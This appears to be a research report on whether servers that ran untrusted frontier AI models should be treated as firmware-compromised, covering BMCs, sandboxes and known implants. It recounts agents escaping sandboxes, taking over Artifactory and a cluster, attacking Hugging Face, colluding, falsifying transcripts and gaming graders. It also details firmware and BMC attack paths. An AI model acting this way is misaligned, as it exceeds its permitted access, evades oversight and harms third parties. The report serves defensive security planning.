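# Assuming hardware stays compromised after running untrusted frontier AI models

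## What it means to assume a server is still compromised

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, usually from a rack in a data centre. AI companies use many thousands of servers to train, run and test frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some of this work is risky by design. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether a model can do serious harm, such as breaking into computers, and they often switch off its safeguards because these could hide what it can do. In an adversarial training run, developers reward or provoke hostile or rule-breaking behaviour, either on purpose or as a known risk of the method. In both cases, a physical server runs commands and programs written by an untrusted model, meaning one that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

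After a server has run an untrusted model, the operator has to decide whether to return it to general use. Operators usually erase the disks, install a fresh operating system and hand the server to the next user. This removes most of what an ordinary intruder leaves behind, but it does not touch code in the server's smaller chips, and an intruder who has planted code there keeps control afterwards. Unauthorised control that survives normal cleaning is called a persistent compromise. Assuming that a server is still compromised means planning for a persistent compromise without having seen any sign of one.

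### The computers inside a server

Firmware is software stored in a chip on a device, where it runs before or beneath the operating system. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains why it lasts: the memory that holds it is non-volatile, so the code stays when the power goes off. Almost every electronic device has some. In one system there may be tens or hundreds of small processors with firmware of their own, according to NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, and the devices often come from different makers. The parts that matter most in an AI server are these:

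| Part | What it does | What it keeps without power |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor and memory | Run the operating system and programs | Nothing of the work in progress: working memory empties |
| Boot firmware (UEFI) | Starts the server and loads the operating system | Its code and settings, usually in a flash chip on the main board |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is off | Its own firmware, user accounts and settings |
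| Network interface card (NIC) | Connects the server to the network | Its firmware and network address, sometimes also code that the main processor runs at start-up |
| Drives | Store the operating system and data | The stored data and, separately, the firmware of the drive's controller |
| Accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) | Do the arithmetic of AI models | Firmware for several components |

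NIST also counts power supplies and fans, since some of them contain a small processor. The BMC stands out because its purpose is to control everything else. It can change boot settings, install firmware updates and determine how the server starts, independently of the operating system, as NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server built for AI work, has one. Several components on each accelerator also run firmware, and several manufacturers make them, according to *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of how hardware could enforce agreements about AI.

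A disk wipe leaves nearly all of this untouched because it overwrites only the storage that a drive offers to the operating system. That storage doesn't include the flash chip on the main board or the chips on the network card or the BMC. A user can therefore replace the entire operating system without changing the hardware and firmware beneath it. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that firmware threats survive reinstallation and even a change of disks.

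Wiping can also miss data inside the drive. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can address 900. Old data may remain in the rest, where ordinary overwriting cannot reach it. Drives offer special commands that cover the whole device, but the operator has to trust that the maker implemented them properly. The drive's controller carries out these commands using its own firmware.

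Settings persist along with code. A server stores its boot order and its rules about which boot software to accept in non-volatile memory. Changes to these settings can therefore leave a server less safe than before, even if all its firmware is the manufacturer's.

### Which servers an untrusted model touches

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to run a command. The inference server holds the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and computes the output. The agent loop, or harness, is a program that reads this output, forwards any request to use a tool, and returns the result to the model for its next step. If the request is a command or code, an execution server runs it inside an isolated environment called a sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing*, from the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes this division between tool calls,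 which run in the main evaluation process, and shell commands, which very often need their own isolated environment.

The execution server is the most exposed of these machines because its job is to run the model's code. An evaluation involves fairly few attempts, but the testers may have asked the model to break into computers. There are far more attempts in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks repeatedly and developers adjust its weights towards the attempts that scored well. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses for both evaluation and reinforcement learning. One unit of nearly 160 servers handles about 3 million sandboxes a day, or roughly 19,000 per server.

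At that volume, small risks add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model's code broke out of one sandbox in a million onto the server running it. A given server would then have about a 2% chance of a break-out each day, and about 43% over thirty days. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but they aren't, because all the sandboxes in a training run serve versions of one model. A method that works once will probably work again, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward.

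Execution servers often have no accelerators. *ROSE* (2026), a training system for AI agents, keeps its task environments in containers without GPUs, on a separate cluster. But this is a design choice, and DeepSeek's platform also runs GPU programs, in containers that it prepares in advance and reuses after what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup".

The server that runs the agent loop should never run the model's code, but it processes the model's output and whatever the sandbox returns, and it may hold credentials for other systems. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first put its hosted agents' loop and sandbox in a single container, so model-generated code ran alongside access tokens. Anthropic then moved the loop out of the container and made the tokens unreachable from the sandbox.

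Training systems differ in where they run the loop. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes two, SkyRL-Agent and VeRL-Tool, that run it inside the training program and run commands elsewhere. SkyRL-Agent also leaves the model's computation to a remote inference server. An intruder who took over the loop in either system would be running alongside the process that changes the model's weights. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), the loop instead runs inside the sandbox and calls a separate inference server. This puts the loop on the execution server, so an operator who distrusts that server can't trust the loop either.

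That leaves the inference server, which holds the most valuable asset, the model's weights, and has the least direct contact with the model's commands. During an evaluation it receives and returns text, so an attack would have to exploit a flaw in the software that handles those requests or come over the network from another machine. DeepSeek isolates its trusted GPU servers from the sandboxes except for one path through a gateway service. Reinforcement learning adds traffic, because the trainer keeps sending updated weights to the inference servers. ROSE runs training attempts on GPUs in a cluster that also serves ordinary requests. Because that hardware alternates between the two jobs, the operator never reaches a point of deciding whether to return it to general use.

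### From a container down to firmware

The further down a model's code got in a server, the more of the server it could have altered. There are four levels of access, with a different barrier between each level and the next.

The highest and least powerful layer is a container, a group of programs that the operating system walls off from the rest. All containers on a server share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. In the sample session that Huang and colleagues print for DeepSeek's platform, the caller asks for a container that starts as administrator, but those rights apply only inside the container.

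A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program on the physical host, the hypervisor, divides the real hardware among several virtual machines. To escape, code has to defeat the hypervisor, which is usually a smaller and better-guarded target than a full kernel. This protection reduces capacity, so one of DeepSeek's servers holds up to 3,200 containers but only 800 small virtual machines, which the platform uses for security-sensitive tasks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also lists a requirement that NIST's test servers run code from outside teams only in virtual machines, to protect the host. AISI offers containers for general use and a virtual-machine option for high-risk evaluations.

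Operators often put containers inside virtual machines, so that code has to get through both. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 an agent under evaluation gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent had crossed one barrier, but had not got past the hypervisor.

Code can gain administrator rights on the physical host by escaping from a virtual machine or by being given those rights from the start. The second case is ordinary, because a customer who rents a bare-metal server gets the whole machine, with no provider software between them and the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson name this kind of rental, along with a successful attack on the BMC, as the circumstances that make attacks on boot firmware feasible in an AI data centre.

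The last level is control of device firmware, which even an administrator on the host does not automatically have. The host can usually send new firmware to a device, since genuine updates arrive that way, but the device may reject it. A device with Secure Boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has cryptographically signed, and one with rollback protection also rejects versions older than the version number stored in secure memory, as Petrie and Aarne explain. Protection at this level therefore varies between devices in the same server.

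Administrator rights inside a rented virtual machine therefore do not extend to the host's firmware. The virtual machine has its own boot firmware, but the host supplies it as software, and altering it affects only that virtual machine. The BMC and the flash chip on the main board are not visible from inside. The main exception is a physical device, such as a GPU, that the provider connects directly to a virtual machine for speed, because the hypervisor then no longer mediates access to that device. The BMC also does not fit neatly into the order of levels, because administrators reach it over a separate management network. Anyone who gets onto that network and past the BMC's login can change the host's firmware without having been in a container or a virtual machine.

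### The assumption and its three forms

Once a server has run an untrusted frontier model's commands, or has been open to attack from a server that did, the operator assumes that any part with rewritable firmware or settings may have been altered. The operator keeps assuming this about each part until a check that an altered part could not have falsified shows that the part is unaltered.

Assuming a server is still compromised is a rule for acting under uncertainty. It means treating the server as if it has a firmware implant, malicious code placed in firmware to survive reboots and reinstallation, whether or not one is there. Finding nothing on a hundred machines would therefore not refute it. Such rules are common in security. NIST, for example, tells organisations to assume that storage media contain information as sensitive as the system they came from, so nobody has to read a disk to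 learn whether it holds secrets. That guidance protects confidentiality by keeping the last user's data from the next user. Wiping was never meant to stop code the last user left in firmware from reaching the next user's data.

An operator might act on a mere possibility of compromise because the potential loss is so large. Let p be the chance that the server carries an implant, L the loss if it then returns to sensitive work, and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent the loss. The precaution is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. If the theft of a model's weights would cost a developer $1 billion and p is one in 10,000, then a precaution is worth up to $100,000 per server. Both inputs are invented, and p is the harder one to estimate. A clean scan lowers p less than one might hope, because the scan usually runs on the server being checked. The level of access the model had is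 a better guide. p should be far smaller for a model that ran in a container inside a virtual machine, with no sign that it escaped, than for one that had a bare-metal server to itself.

Under the weak form of the assumption, the server may return to any kind of work once every device has passed a fresh check or received a known copy of its firmware. On a mailing list of OpenStack, an open-source cloud software project, one participant answering Jeremy Stanley preferred the second option. They would assume "zero trust in the hardware after use" and reset or overwrite everything before the next user arrives, without trying to detect tampering. The weak form keeps the hardware fully useful, but it relies most heavily on checks such as attestation, a signed report of what firmware a device started with. Every such check depends on a root of trust, a component that the operator has to assume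 works correctly because, by NIST's definition, nothing can detect its misbehaviour.

In the middle form, the operator stops trying to restore full trust in the server and never again uses it for sensitive work, such as holding valuable weights, storing customers' data or signing keys, or managing other machines. The server can still run sandboxes for the next evaluation, where the operator expects hostile code anyway. The operator has to keep it permanently separate from the trusted fleet, in networking as well as job scheduling, because a compromised server in a harmless role can still attack neighbouring machines.

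In its strong form, the assumption means destroying the machine, or at least every part of it that could hold altered code. Under NIST's guidance on media, an owner may similarly have to destroy a storage device that cannot be effectively sanitised. Destruction is the only form that requires no confidence in any check of the old hardware, but the owner loses the hardware's full value. It also cannot undo what the server did while it was running, such as spreading an implant to a second machine that remains in service.

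## What AI models have done to the machines they ran on

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its models had taken over some of the machines they ran on. In the worst incident, in July, agents under evaluation escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block hacking requests.

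Two staff members from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

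### How far down the agents got

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a commercial program that stores software packages, and many sandboxes shared one copy of it and one password. A service like this sits outside the sandbox but has to accept requests from inside it. Artifactory was the route to much of what the agents later gained.

The trouble began in training, well before the July evaluation. In May, according to OpenAI, an agent in one training task had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed. By 26 May, other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. In a different training task, an agent had to give a post a particular timestamp but had no button for setting one. It found that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to gain the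 same rights over its wider environment, and changed the time. The model earned a reward for this kind of behaviour, and OpenAI's later review found that such probing grew more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

Neither task involved hacking, so an operator who distrusted only the servers used for dangerous-capability evaluations would have missed both cases. The behaviour is also not limited to one developer's models. METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, and cites an incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own cyber tests.

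On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of Artifactory. They created an account and installed plugins that let them run commands on Artifactory. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents kept this control until 4 July, when their traffic made the service unavailable.

On 9 July two agents independently gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around their sandboxes. On 19 July agents got out of one of Artifactory's containers and gained administrator rights on the worker node, the machine whose kernel those containers shared. The kernel flaw they used was already public. The same day, agents took control of the whole cluster of jointly managed machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. The first alert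 came at 12:03 UTC, the agents had taken over the node by 15:59, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

The node belonged to a managed cloud service, and OpenAI does not say whether it was a physical server or a virtual machine. If it was a virtual machine, administrator rights on it would not normally have given the agents access to the hardware's firmware.

Agents also interfered with the software that recorded what they did. METR found that some had escaped their containers and replaced part of the system that executes tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of this, though every case the reviewers found was a small test. Other agents set up automatic programs that sent information back to the group after the agent's run had ended. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected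 the logs that its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. An operator deciding what to do with a used server should not treat the transcript as a complete record of what happened on it.

### Two cleanups

OpenAI's responders reimaged the worker nodes they knew to be compromised, overwriting the disks with a clean copy of the system. They also began fully rebuilding the cluster, the managed cloud service, the database and the storage. Replacing all of this meant they didn't have to work out exactly which parts the agents had changed. They removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI also removed Artifactory from that research environment and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine.

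OpenAI describes restrictions on the model but no comparable ones on the hardware. By 25 July it had stopped all training and inference on the research model and its derivatives. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage and deleted the copies left in their old locations, but on 29 July staff found one more version from the same family still running.

Hugging Face cleaned up its own systems before it knew whose agents had attacked them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that gained control of at least one node and moved into several clusters over a weekend. The company rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials, and checked that its container images and published packages were clean. OpenAI later found that its agents had run commands on 41 Hugging Face production workers.

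Hugging Face seems to have rebuilt far more machines than it had proved were compromised. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training institute, reports that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images. Its responders could not tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide deep in an operating system to keep an intruder in control. Some confusion was to be expected, since agents practising attacks leave pieces of them behind. The logs were also unreliable, because the more than 17,000 recorded events included the agents' monologues and evidence the agents had unintentionally made up. Lee advises rebuilding from known-good images rather than trying to reconstruct what such an intruder did. He also co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), whose summary lists immutable infrastructure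 (servers that operators replace instead of repairing) and mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked.

Hugging Face could not confirm that a machine was clean, so it treated the machine as compromised and replaced its software with clean images. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to firmware, which is harder to inspect than a disk and which the clean images did not replace.

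### What outlived the cleaning

A rebuild gives little protection if a way in remains open. OpenAI had already rebuilt Artifactory once, two weeks before the larger cleanup. It brought a fresh copy online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and removed the shared password from new workloads. Cyber evaluations resumed the next day. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. By 13 July they had also regained administrator access.

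The agents got back in through other, previously unknown flaws in the same product. OpenAI does not attribute their return to anything left on the old machine. But the research model had been in training while the earlier message board and the accidental internet access existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a new board more obvious to its agents. That tendency was stored in the model's weights, so work on the servers could not remove it.

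In the other case, on 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' login tokens. Six days later, in a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found the stolen key material, along with code for using it, in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read. They used it to become administrators. OpenAI notes that since they could make new credentials at will, they "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target". OpenAI had not done a cleanup between the theft and the reuse, so this was not a case of access surviving a cleanup. But reimaging a server would not have cancelled the key, which stays valid until its owner replaces it.

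Agents also stored their own container image in Artifactory under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload loaded it. If a freshly cleaned server had loaded it, that server would immediately have been running the agents' code again.

| What the agents left | Where it was | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | Artifactory's list of users | Deleting the accounts |
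| Plugins that ran commands | Artifactory's installation | Rebuilding the service |
| A stolen signing key | Artifactory's storage and an outside website | Replacing the key |
| A substituted container image | Artifactory's storage | Deleting it and fetching the original again |
| A habit of looking for ways round barriers | The model's weights | Retraining or withdrawing the model |

Everything in this list except the last row is ordinary software or data, which an operator with full control of the service can find and remove.

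### What the accounts contain about firmware

OpenAI does not mention firmware, BMCs or attestation in its report. Hugging Face does not mention firmware in its disclosure, and neither does Lee in the article for SANS. Neither company reports finding altered firmware or running a check that would have found it.

The lack of any mention of firmware is hard to interpret. Responders may have examined it and found nothing worth publishing, judged that the agents never came near it, or not considered it. They may also have been unable to check. OpenAI says the agents harvested credentials from Hugging Face workers in four public cloud regions. Public cloud providers normally manage the hardware's firmware, so Hugging Face may have had no way to inspect it. The same may be true of OpenAI and its managed cluster.

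The scope that METR and OpenAI agreed on for the independent review ended on 13 July, six days before agents reached the worker node. It also excluded how far the compromise extended and whether the cleanup was adequate.

### An AI-found flaw in boot firmware

The best recent evidence on whether AI models could attack firmware, as distinct from whether any has, concerns EDK II, the open-source code from which most hardware makers build their boot firmware. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a review system built on Google's Gemini models found a critical flaw in EDK II in May 2026, and that an unreleased Anthropic model independently found the same flaw in early September. The flaw dates from April 2008.

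The flaw affects servers that load their operating system over the network instead of from a disk. An attacker who can reach such a server while it is starting can run code on it before the operating system loads, without a password. The attack works only during the network start-up, and it just crashes the machine unless the attacker knows which build of the firmware the server uses. In Google's laboratory test, a server started an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot, which should have prevented this, was still switched on.

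Both models found a flaw, but neither planted an implant. Google's engineers built the demonstration after the AI system flagged the error. Running code at start-up is also different from changing the flash chip's contents. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's model worked from the source code alone, but this depended on EDK II being open source. Makers of other server parts often keep their firmware's source secret. Anthropic's model also wrote a fix, tests and detection rules, which the company's researchers verified before sending the fix to the project's maintainers.

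Companies use network start-up to reimage servers in bulk, so the flaw can leave a server vulnerable during the step that is supposed to clean it. The obvious precautions are to install the corrected boot firmware first and to reimage on a network that no untrusted machine can reach. The corrected code exists, but each manufacturer has to build it into firmware for each model of server. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months.

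The part of EDK II that contains this flaw may have others that are still undiscovered. It has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and this flaw remained after researchers disclosed nine others there in January 2024. A server can therefore run exactly the firmware its manufacturer intended and still be open to attack.

Models have also become better at getting through the layers above firmware. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model developed against browsers, phones and operating systems. One remotely runs code on a Linux machine without its user doing anything. Operating systems are among the barriers between a sandbox and a server's devices, though none of the five attacks targets firmware.

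### Is the assumption warranted?

The first reason to assume compromise is how quickly the agents advanced. In early May an agent failed to get a file from the internet, and by 19 July agents controlled a cluster. In the same year AI systems found a serious flaw in boot firmware that people had overlooked since 2008. Planting implants in servers' firmware is known to be possible, because human attackers have already done it. But the record contains no case of a single model getting all the way from inside a sandbox to a device's firmware. The models that studied EDK II had its source code and worked in very different conditions from the July agents.

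No AI model is known to have left an implant in the hardware it ran on, but how much weight this deserves depends on how hard anyone has looked. Let p again be the chance, before any inspection, that a server carries an implant, and let q be the chance that an inspection would find an implant if there were one. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the server carries an implant falls to p(1 − q) / (1 − pq). If p is 1%, an invented figure, an inspection that finds nine in ten implants lowers the chance to about 0.1%, but one that finds only one in ten lowers it to about 0.9%. Reading logs and reimaging disks would reveal very few firmware implants, so the investigations at OpenAI and Hugging Face should barely change anyone's estimate.

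A developer could get better evidence by testing a random sample of its used execution servers. If it examined the firmware of 300 servers by a reliable method and found every one clean, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such servers carried an implant. Neither company gives such a figure in its account of the incident. The result would apply only to the models that had used those servers, and a more capable successor would need a new sample.

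The strongest objections to the assumption concern which machines a model can reach. Execution servers are usually separate from inference servers, and OpenAI does not describe its agents reaching the machines that hold weights. Many sandboxes also run inside virtual machines. Isolation held in at least one case. Agents took over a customer's container on Modal, a cloud computing provider, but Modal confirmed that they had not compromised its platform.

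However, services shared across sandboxes can weaken this separation. Artifactory served many sandboxes, and agents used it to escape theirs. OpenAI now designs its research systems on the basis that a node or even a whole cluster may be compromised, and tries to limit what a compromised one could reach. This is a version of the assumption this report examines, but OpenAI describes it only for machines in use, not for hardware about to be repurposed.

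Altering firmware is harder than using a stolen key, because firmware differs from one device to the next and a mistake can leave the machine unable to start. The July agents had easier options and used them. This is a good reason to expect a stolen key or an extra account before a firmware implant, and to spend the first hours of any cleanup on keys and accounts. It is a weaker reason to expect that firmware will stay untouched, because once operators routinely replace keys and rebuild servers, the easier methods stop working and an intruder gains more from surviving a reinstall.

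The agents' aims also make a firmware implant less likely, at least for now. METR concludes that they were mostly trying to fool the program that scored their tasks, and an agent that wants a passing score gains little from controlling the server a month later. But some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own task to get information for the others, and a few arranged for messages to go out after their own runs ended. Agents also put considerable work into predicting and triggering the resets that wiped their containers. None of this amounts to a plan to keep access after a cleanup, but agents that cooperate across runs have more use for lasting access than agents working alone.

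It is fair to put the burden of proof on the developer, because it decides to run the model with its safeguards off, and only it or its cloud provider can inspect the hardware. The damage may also fall on an outsider, as it did on Hugging Face, and outsiders are badly placed to supply the evidence themselves. METR's reviewers had to request data from OpenAI because they had no direct access to its infrastructure, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. A developer can record how much access the model had and state what its checks would have caught, but it would be unreasonable to demand proof that no implant exists, since no inspection can provide it.

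Present evidence does not justify treating every server that has run a frontier model's code as though its firmware were compromised. If the code ran in a container inside a virtual machine and there is no sign of an escape, the operator's effort is better spent replacing credentials and rebuilding shared services. But if a model has had administrator rights on a physical host, whether it broke in or the operator gave it the whole machine, only each device's own protections could have stopped it from changing the firmware. If OpenAI's worker node was a physical server, this applies to it too, and reimaging its disk did not check its firmware.

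## Implants in boot firmware and management controllers

Human attackers have been hiding code in firmware for years. The best-documented cases involve two parts of the main board, the boot firmware and the baseboard management controller (BMC). Both keep their code in flash chips that stay in place when the operator changes the disk, and either can take over a newly installed operating system.

### What each part can see and change

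Boot firmware runs before any security software on the machine starts. An implant there can alter the kernel as it loads into memory, or write a program to the disk and make the operating system run it. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the implant, which can infect the new copy at the next start.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) runs alongside the operating system, while boot firmware runs before it. In *Lights Out*, an August 2026 conference talk, HD Moore, founder of the network inventory company runZero, points out that the BMC runs on standby power, so it starts when someone plugs the server in and stops only when the mains power goes off. One login to a BMC can give control of the server's keyboard, screen and power.

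HPE's iLO 4, a BMC, can read and write a 16-megabyte window of the host's working memory without the host's operating system seeing it. NVIDIA's researchers used a BMC to turn off Secure Boot by changing settings in the host's flash chip. An intruder who controls a BMC like that could undo a repair to the boot firmware, so making the repair is of little use while the BMC is still suspect.

The host can also access the BMC, which matters a great deal if a model has had sole use of a bare-metal server. Many servers have an internal channel through which an administrator on the host can add BMC accounts, set passwords and send new firmware. According to Moore, this channel does not require a BMC password. On two widely used older BMC chips, software on the host can also read and write all of the BMC's memory unless the firmware blocks it. A model with administrator rights on the host might therefore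 reach the BMC without using the management network.

| From | To | What the connection can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Operating system | Altering the kernel during start-up, writing files to the system disk |
| BMC | Host | Typing at the console, choosing the start-up image, switching the power; on some models, changing memory or boot flash |
| Host administrator | BMC | Adding accounts and sending firmware, often without a password; on older chips, changing the BMC's memory |
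| Network | BMC | Logging in with a password, or getting past the login through a flaw |

The BMC's network link may be less separate from the host's than the operator thinks. Some servers give the BMC its own port and cable, while others let it share the host's port, behind firewall rules written for the host. Many boards support both, and on several brands an administrator can switch between them with a command. An operator who relies on a separate management network should check this setting before and after an exposed run.

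### LoJax and MoonBounce

In September 2018, the security company ESET described LoJax, the first boot firmware implant found in real use (ESET, 2018). ESET attributes it to Sednit, a hacking group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. The targets were a few government organisations in the Balkans and Central and Eastern Europe, and ESET established that the group had written its code into the flash chip of at least one machine. The implant's only function was to put ordinary malware on the Windows disk and make it run at start-up. It could survive an operating system reinstall and a disk replacement.

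In May 2018 Arbor Networks described altered copies of LoJack, an anti-theft program, that contacted the attackers' servers instead of the maker's. ESET then examined the machines that these copies had targeted and found tools for reading and rewriting boot firmware. Genuine LoJack also keeps a module in the firmware of many laptops, so that it survives if a thief reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk.

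Removing LoJax requires reflashing the chip by hand with a clean image for that particular motherboard, or replacing the board. Secure Boot does not protect against LoJax, because it checks code that comes from outside the flash chip and LoJax is inside it. ESET first said that it did, and had to correct its advice.

MoonBounce, which Kaspersky reported in January 2022, was harder to detect than LoJax. LoJax added a module to the firmware, whereas MoonBounce modified a component that was already there. Its malicious code ran only in memory and left nothing on the disk. Kaspersky found the implant through the logs of a firmware scanner that it had built into its security products in 2019. The company dates the detection to spring 2021 but says that its analysts became aware of the compromise at the end of that year.

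Kaspersky found the implant on one machine and more ordinary malware on others in the same network. With medium to high confidence, it attributes the attack to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group, or to someone close to that group. It could not determine how the attackers wrote to the flash chip, but assumes they did so remotely.

Some malware that runs at start-up doesn't last this long. Kaspersky contrasts MoonBounce with several implants that infect the boot files on a disk, including one in the FinSpy surveillance toolset. Formatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system normally removes these implants, so an operator's usual cleaning deals with part of the problem.

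### iLOBleed and the false update

iLO is HPE's name for its BMC. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* describes how Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, discovered an implant there in 2021 while investigating attacks on Iranian organisations that went back to 2020. The implant, iLOBleed, survived reinstallation of the operating system. The attackers used it to wipe the servers' disks, and set it to repeat the wipe at intervals in case an administrator rebuilt the machine.

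iLOBleed also interfered with the obvious cure. When an administrator tried to install new BMC firmware, the implant blocked the update, displayed a convincing imitation of the process and then reported the new version number. Amnpardaz noticed because HP had considerably changed the design of iLO's web pages between versions, and the infected controllers were showing a new version number on old-looking pages. More careful attackers could have copied the new design too.

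The update procedure is also a weakness. An operator who updates a BMC through its own web page relies on the BMC to receive the new image, write it to flash and report the result. An implant that controls the BMC controls all of those steps, so a report of success is no evidence of whether the chip is clean. An inventory tool that marks a BMC as safe because it reports the current version has the same weakness.

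HPE and Amnpardaz disagreed about which servers were still at risk. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support forum, a customer posted a reply from HPE support saying that the company had patched the flaw in 2017 and that the newer iLO 5 was not affected. Someone from Amnpardaz answered that the team had seen attacks affect the firmware of fully patched servers, including some with iLO 5, although it had found the lasting implant only in iLO 4. The same person added that a patch might not help, because an implant already in place could fake the update, and an attacker could return an uninfected server to an older, vulnerable version, infect it and then update it again.

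A fix existed, as HPE said, but an operator with a suspect server has to know when it was installed, because a patch helps much less if the intruder got in first. Amnpardaz later released an open-source tool for inspecting the firmware, which few products had been able to do. According to Amnpardaz's *HP iLO Security*, the tool copies out the firmware and compares it with known-good versions.

### BMC flaws found in 2025 and 2026

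An intruder must get into the BMC before planting an implant, and researchers have recently found many ways in. In March 2025 Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) supplies to many server makers. The flaw let a remote attacker act as administrator without a password. On 25 June, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active exploitation. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that no BMC flaw had appeared in the catalogue before. The attackers exploiting the flaw were not necessarily planting implants.

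NVIDIA's team had already examined AMI firmware from the kind of servers used in data centres, working from a copy of the device's firmware without source code. The team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine, one of which gave control of the BMC without a login. The firmware lacked several protections against memory errors that are standard in modern software. The researchers also got from the BMC into the host's operating system without a password. They reported the flaws to AMI, which patched them and coordinated the fixes with its customers.

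In January 2025 Supermicro, a large server maker, fixed a flaw that NVIDIA's researchers had found in the check that should keep unauthorised firmware out of the BMC. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that Binarly, another firmware security company, had bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro issued new fixes, and Binarly bypassed those as well. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) examined a third round of fixes from January 2026 and concluded that the problem was now solved. An intruder needed administrative access to the BMC to use any of these flaws, but could then install persistent firmware that also gave control of the host.

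For about a year, an operator could have installed every update Supermicro offered and still had a BMC that would accept altered firmware. Anyone deciding what to do with a used server from that period needs to know which firmware it had when the untrusted model ran, since a safe version may have replaced a vulnerable one afterward.

In an August 2026 talk, Moore reported 123 confirmed findings in devices from 31 vendors, nine of them critical and 14 high in severity. Most require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, give an attacker administrator rights without one. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists HPE, Dell, Supermicro and AMI products among those affected. runZero is withholding the details of individual flaws until the vendors have had time to respond.

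runZero also measured how many devices these flaws expose:

| | Public internet | Inside corporate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-management devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Open without a password through older flaws | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Open without a password once the new flaws count | 22.9% | 29.2% |

The internet figures are probably too low. About 22% of the hosts that answered were decoys, which security teams set up to attract attackers, and runZero left them in the total. Without them, the last internet figure would be roughly 29%, almost the same as inside companies. A week before the talk, Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reported a much lower exposure count from a separate team. Neither count is specific to AI developers' servers, and a well-run data centre keeps its BMCs off the internet.

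AI models helped Moore do this work. Over one month they processed 38 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, about half of them for the measurements. The project unpacked 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and translated much of the machine code back into readable form for the models to study. The vendor audits produced 620 leads, many of which Moore discarded as duplicates or already known. The project's ledgers also contain 396 write-ups of failed experiments.

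The models that found the EDK II flaw could read its published source code. Moore's project shows that models can also help find flaws in firmware whose source is secret, so secrecy offers less protection than it once did. But a person still directed the work and tested findings on nine physical servers. An agent inside a sandbox would have no such equipment. Moore also found it hard to get from control of a BMC's software to its firmware, and harder still to get from there to the host.

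### Signed updates and protected flash

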